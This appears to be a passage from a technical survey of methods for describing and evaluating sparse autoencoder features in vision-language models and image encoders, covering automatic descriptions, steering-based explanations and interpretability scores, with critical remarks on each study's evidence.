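In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025), Zhang, Shen and colleagues brought SAEs to generative vision-language models. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, using about 779,000 samples of the model's fine-tuning data. The SAE has 131,072 features, of which up to 256 are active on each token. Doubling the number of features did not lower the loss.

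The description step resembles Xu and colleagues' method for neurons. Zhang and colleagues ran 46,684 images through the model, averaged each feature's activation over the 576 patches of each image, and kept the five images with the highest averages for each feature. They blacked out the inactive patches and gave the images to LLaVA-OV-72B, a larger vision-language model, whose output was either a description of what the visible parts had in common or a statement that it could not give one. Averaging over patches favours images where the feature is active over a large area, so a feature that responds strongly to one small object may get poor example images.

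To score a description, they shortened it to a phrase such as "train tracks" and, like Xu and colleagues, used a segmentation model to mark the matching area. Across 5,000 features, the marked area and the active patches had an average intersection over union of 0.20, compared with 0.005 when they substituted random images. The baseline is weak because a random image will usually contain neither the concept nor much activation. They also computed the score on the five most activating images, which the explainer apparently saw, so we can't tell from it whether a description holds for new images.

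Scores were highest for materials (0.39) and lowest for colours (0.10). People judged the descriptions consistent with the highlighted areas in 75% of 120 evaluations, and GPT-4o in 89% of 600. They disagreed most about colours and parts of objects, where GPT-4o accepted 92% and 90% of the descriptions and people accepted 60% of each. GPT-4o was therefore probably too lenient.

Zhang and colleagues also fixed features at high values to see how the output changed. Fixing a feature for canoes and kayaks changed the opening of a story from a cosy living room to paddling on calm water. When a user asked about the model's feelings, it first said that it had none, but it answered "happiness" once a feature related to happiness was fixed. These are single examples, and they show that the features affect what the model writes, not that the model has feelings.

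### Describing a feature by steering

This kind of intervention can also produce the description itself. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give a vision-language model a blank white image and add a feature's direction $d_i$ to the vector $h$ at every position in one layer of its image encoder:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,d_i$$

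They then ask the model what the picture shows. If the feature represents branches, the model should describe branches even though the picture is empty. The method needs no query set and only one run per feature, but the researchers still need images to train the SAE. They also need to choose the strength $\alpha$, and used 500 validation features to do so.

The steering method was tested on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 8,192 features trained on ImageNet. It was compared with describing the five images that most activate a feature, either with the inactive areas hidden or with activation shown as a heatmap, and with a hybrid that steers the model while it processes those images. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much the described area overlaps with the active patches on new images, and AUC measures how well the feature's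 activation separates pictures generated from the description from random ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Gemma 3, IoU | Gemma 3, AUC | InternVL3, IoU | InternVL3, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top images, rest hidden | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Combined, rest hidden | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
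| Combined, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Steering alone matches the other methods on location but is clearly worse on AUC. One reason may be that steering reveals what a feature makes the language model write, while AUC measures what activates the feature. In language models, descriptions of the output also did worse than exemplars at predicting what activates a unit. The combined method does best, but its lead is large only on AUC and a related measure. Both measures use generated pictures, so they are poor at detecting descriptions that are too narrow.

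If a feature responds to branches but its top images all show birds on branches, an explainer that sees those images tends to mention the bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which steering and top images differed most in location score. In each model, the top-image method with heatmaps named an animal for 125 features for which steering had named a background. Hiding the inactive areas of the images reduced this to 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. The mistake is probably rarer in general, because these 300 features were the most extreme cases.

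Steering descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and top-image descriptions scored higher when they agreed with the steering description of the same feature. Agreement between the two could serve as an easy check on a top-image description. A researcher could steer with a neuron's output weights in the same way, since they are also a direction, but Ferrando and colleagues worked only with SAE features.

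### How interpretable vision SAEs are

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether features that reconstruct an image model's activations well are also easy to describe. They trained three kinds of SAE on the patch vectors of three image encoders, using three sets of photographs, for a total of 27 combinations. Their scoring method adapts the explain-and-simulate procedure to images by turning them into text. It divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA-1.5 captions each square. Gemma is both explainer and simulator, working only from the captions. It describes a feature from five of its top ten images, then predicts the feature's activation in each square of the other five and of five random images.

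The table summarises the nine combinations for each kind of SAE. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs, and the last column averages the nine mean scores:

| Kind of SAE | Share of features active | $R^2$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.35 |

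Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, much as Gandelsman and colleagues' method picked words for CLIP's neurons. All combinations reconstructed the activations well, but none had a mean score above 0.44. One TopK SAE had an $R^2$ of 0.95 but a score of only 0.02. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that people can understand the features.

The low scores are weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because these SAEs were hardly sparse. Half of the features were active at once in the original design and a fifth in TopK, compared with at most 0.2% in Zhang and colleagues' SAE. The captions also lose visual detail, and an error by the captioner, the explainer or the simulator can lower a score. The comparison covers only SAE features, not the encoders' own neurons, so it can't show which are easier to interpret in these models.

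The score did not correlate with another common measure of SAE quality, whether a feature responds to only one kind of image, and it correlated at most weakly with two others, reconstruction quality and sparsity. At least one of these measures must therefore be a poor guide to what people find interpretable.

A survey of 16 people gives some support to the caption-based score. Participants described two features, for branches and for water, and predicted their activations on 20 images. On the 14 images where the feature was active somewhere, participants' accuracy correlated with Gemma's at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma predicted better than the average participant for both features (0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.51 and 0.63), even though it had only captions and the participants had the images.
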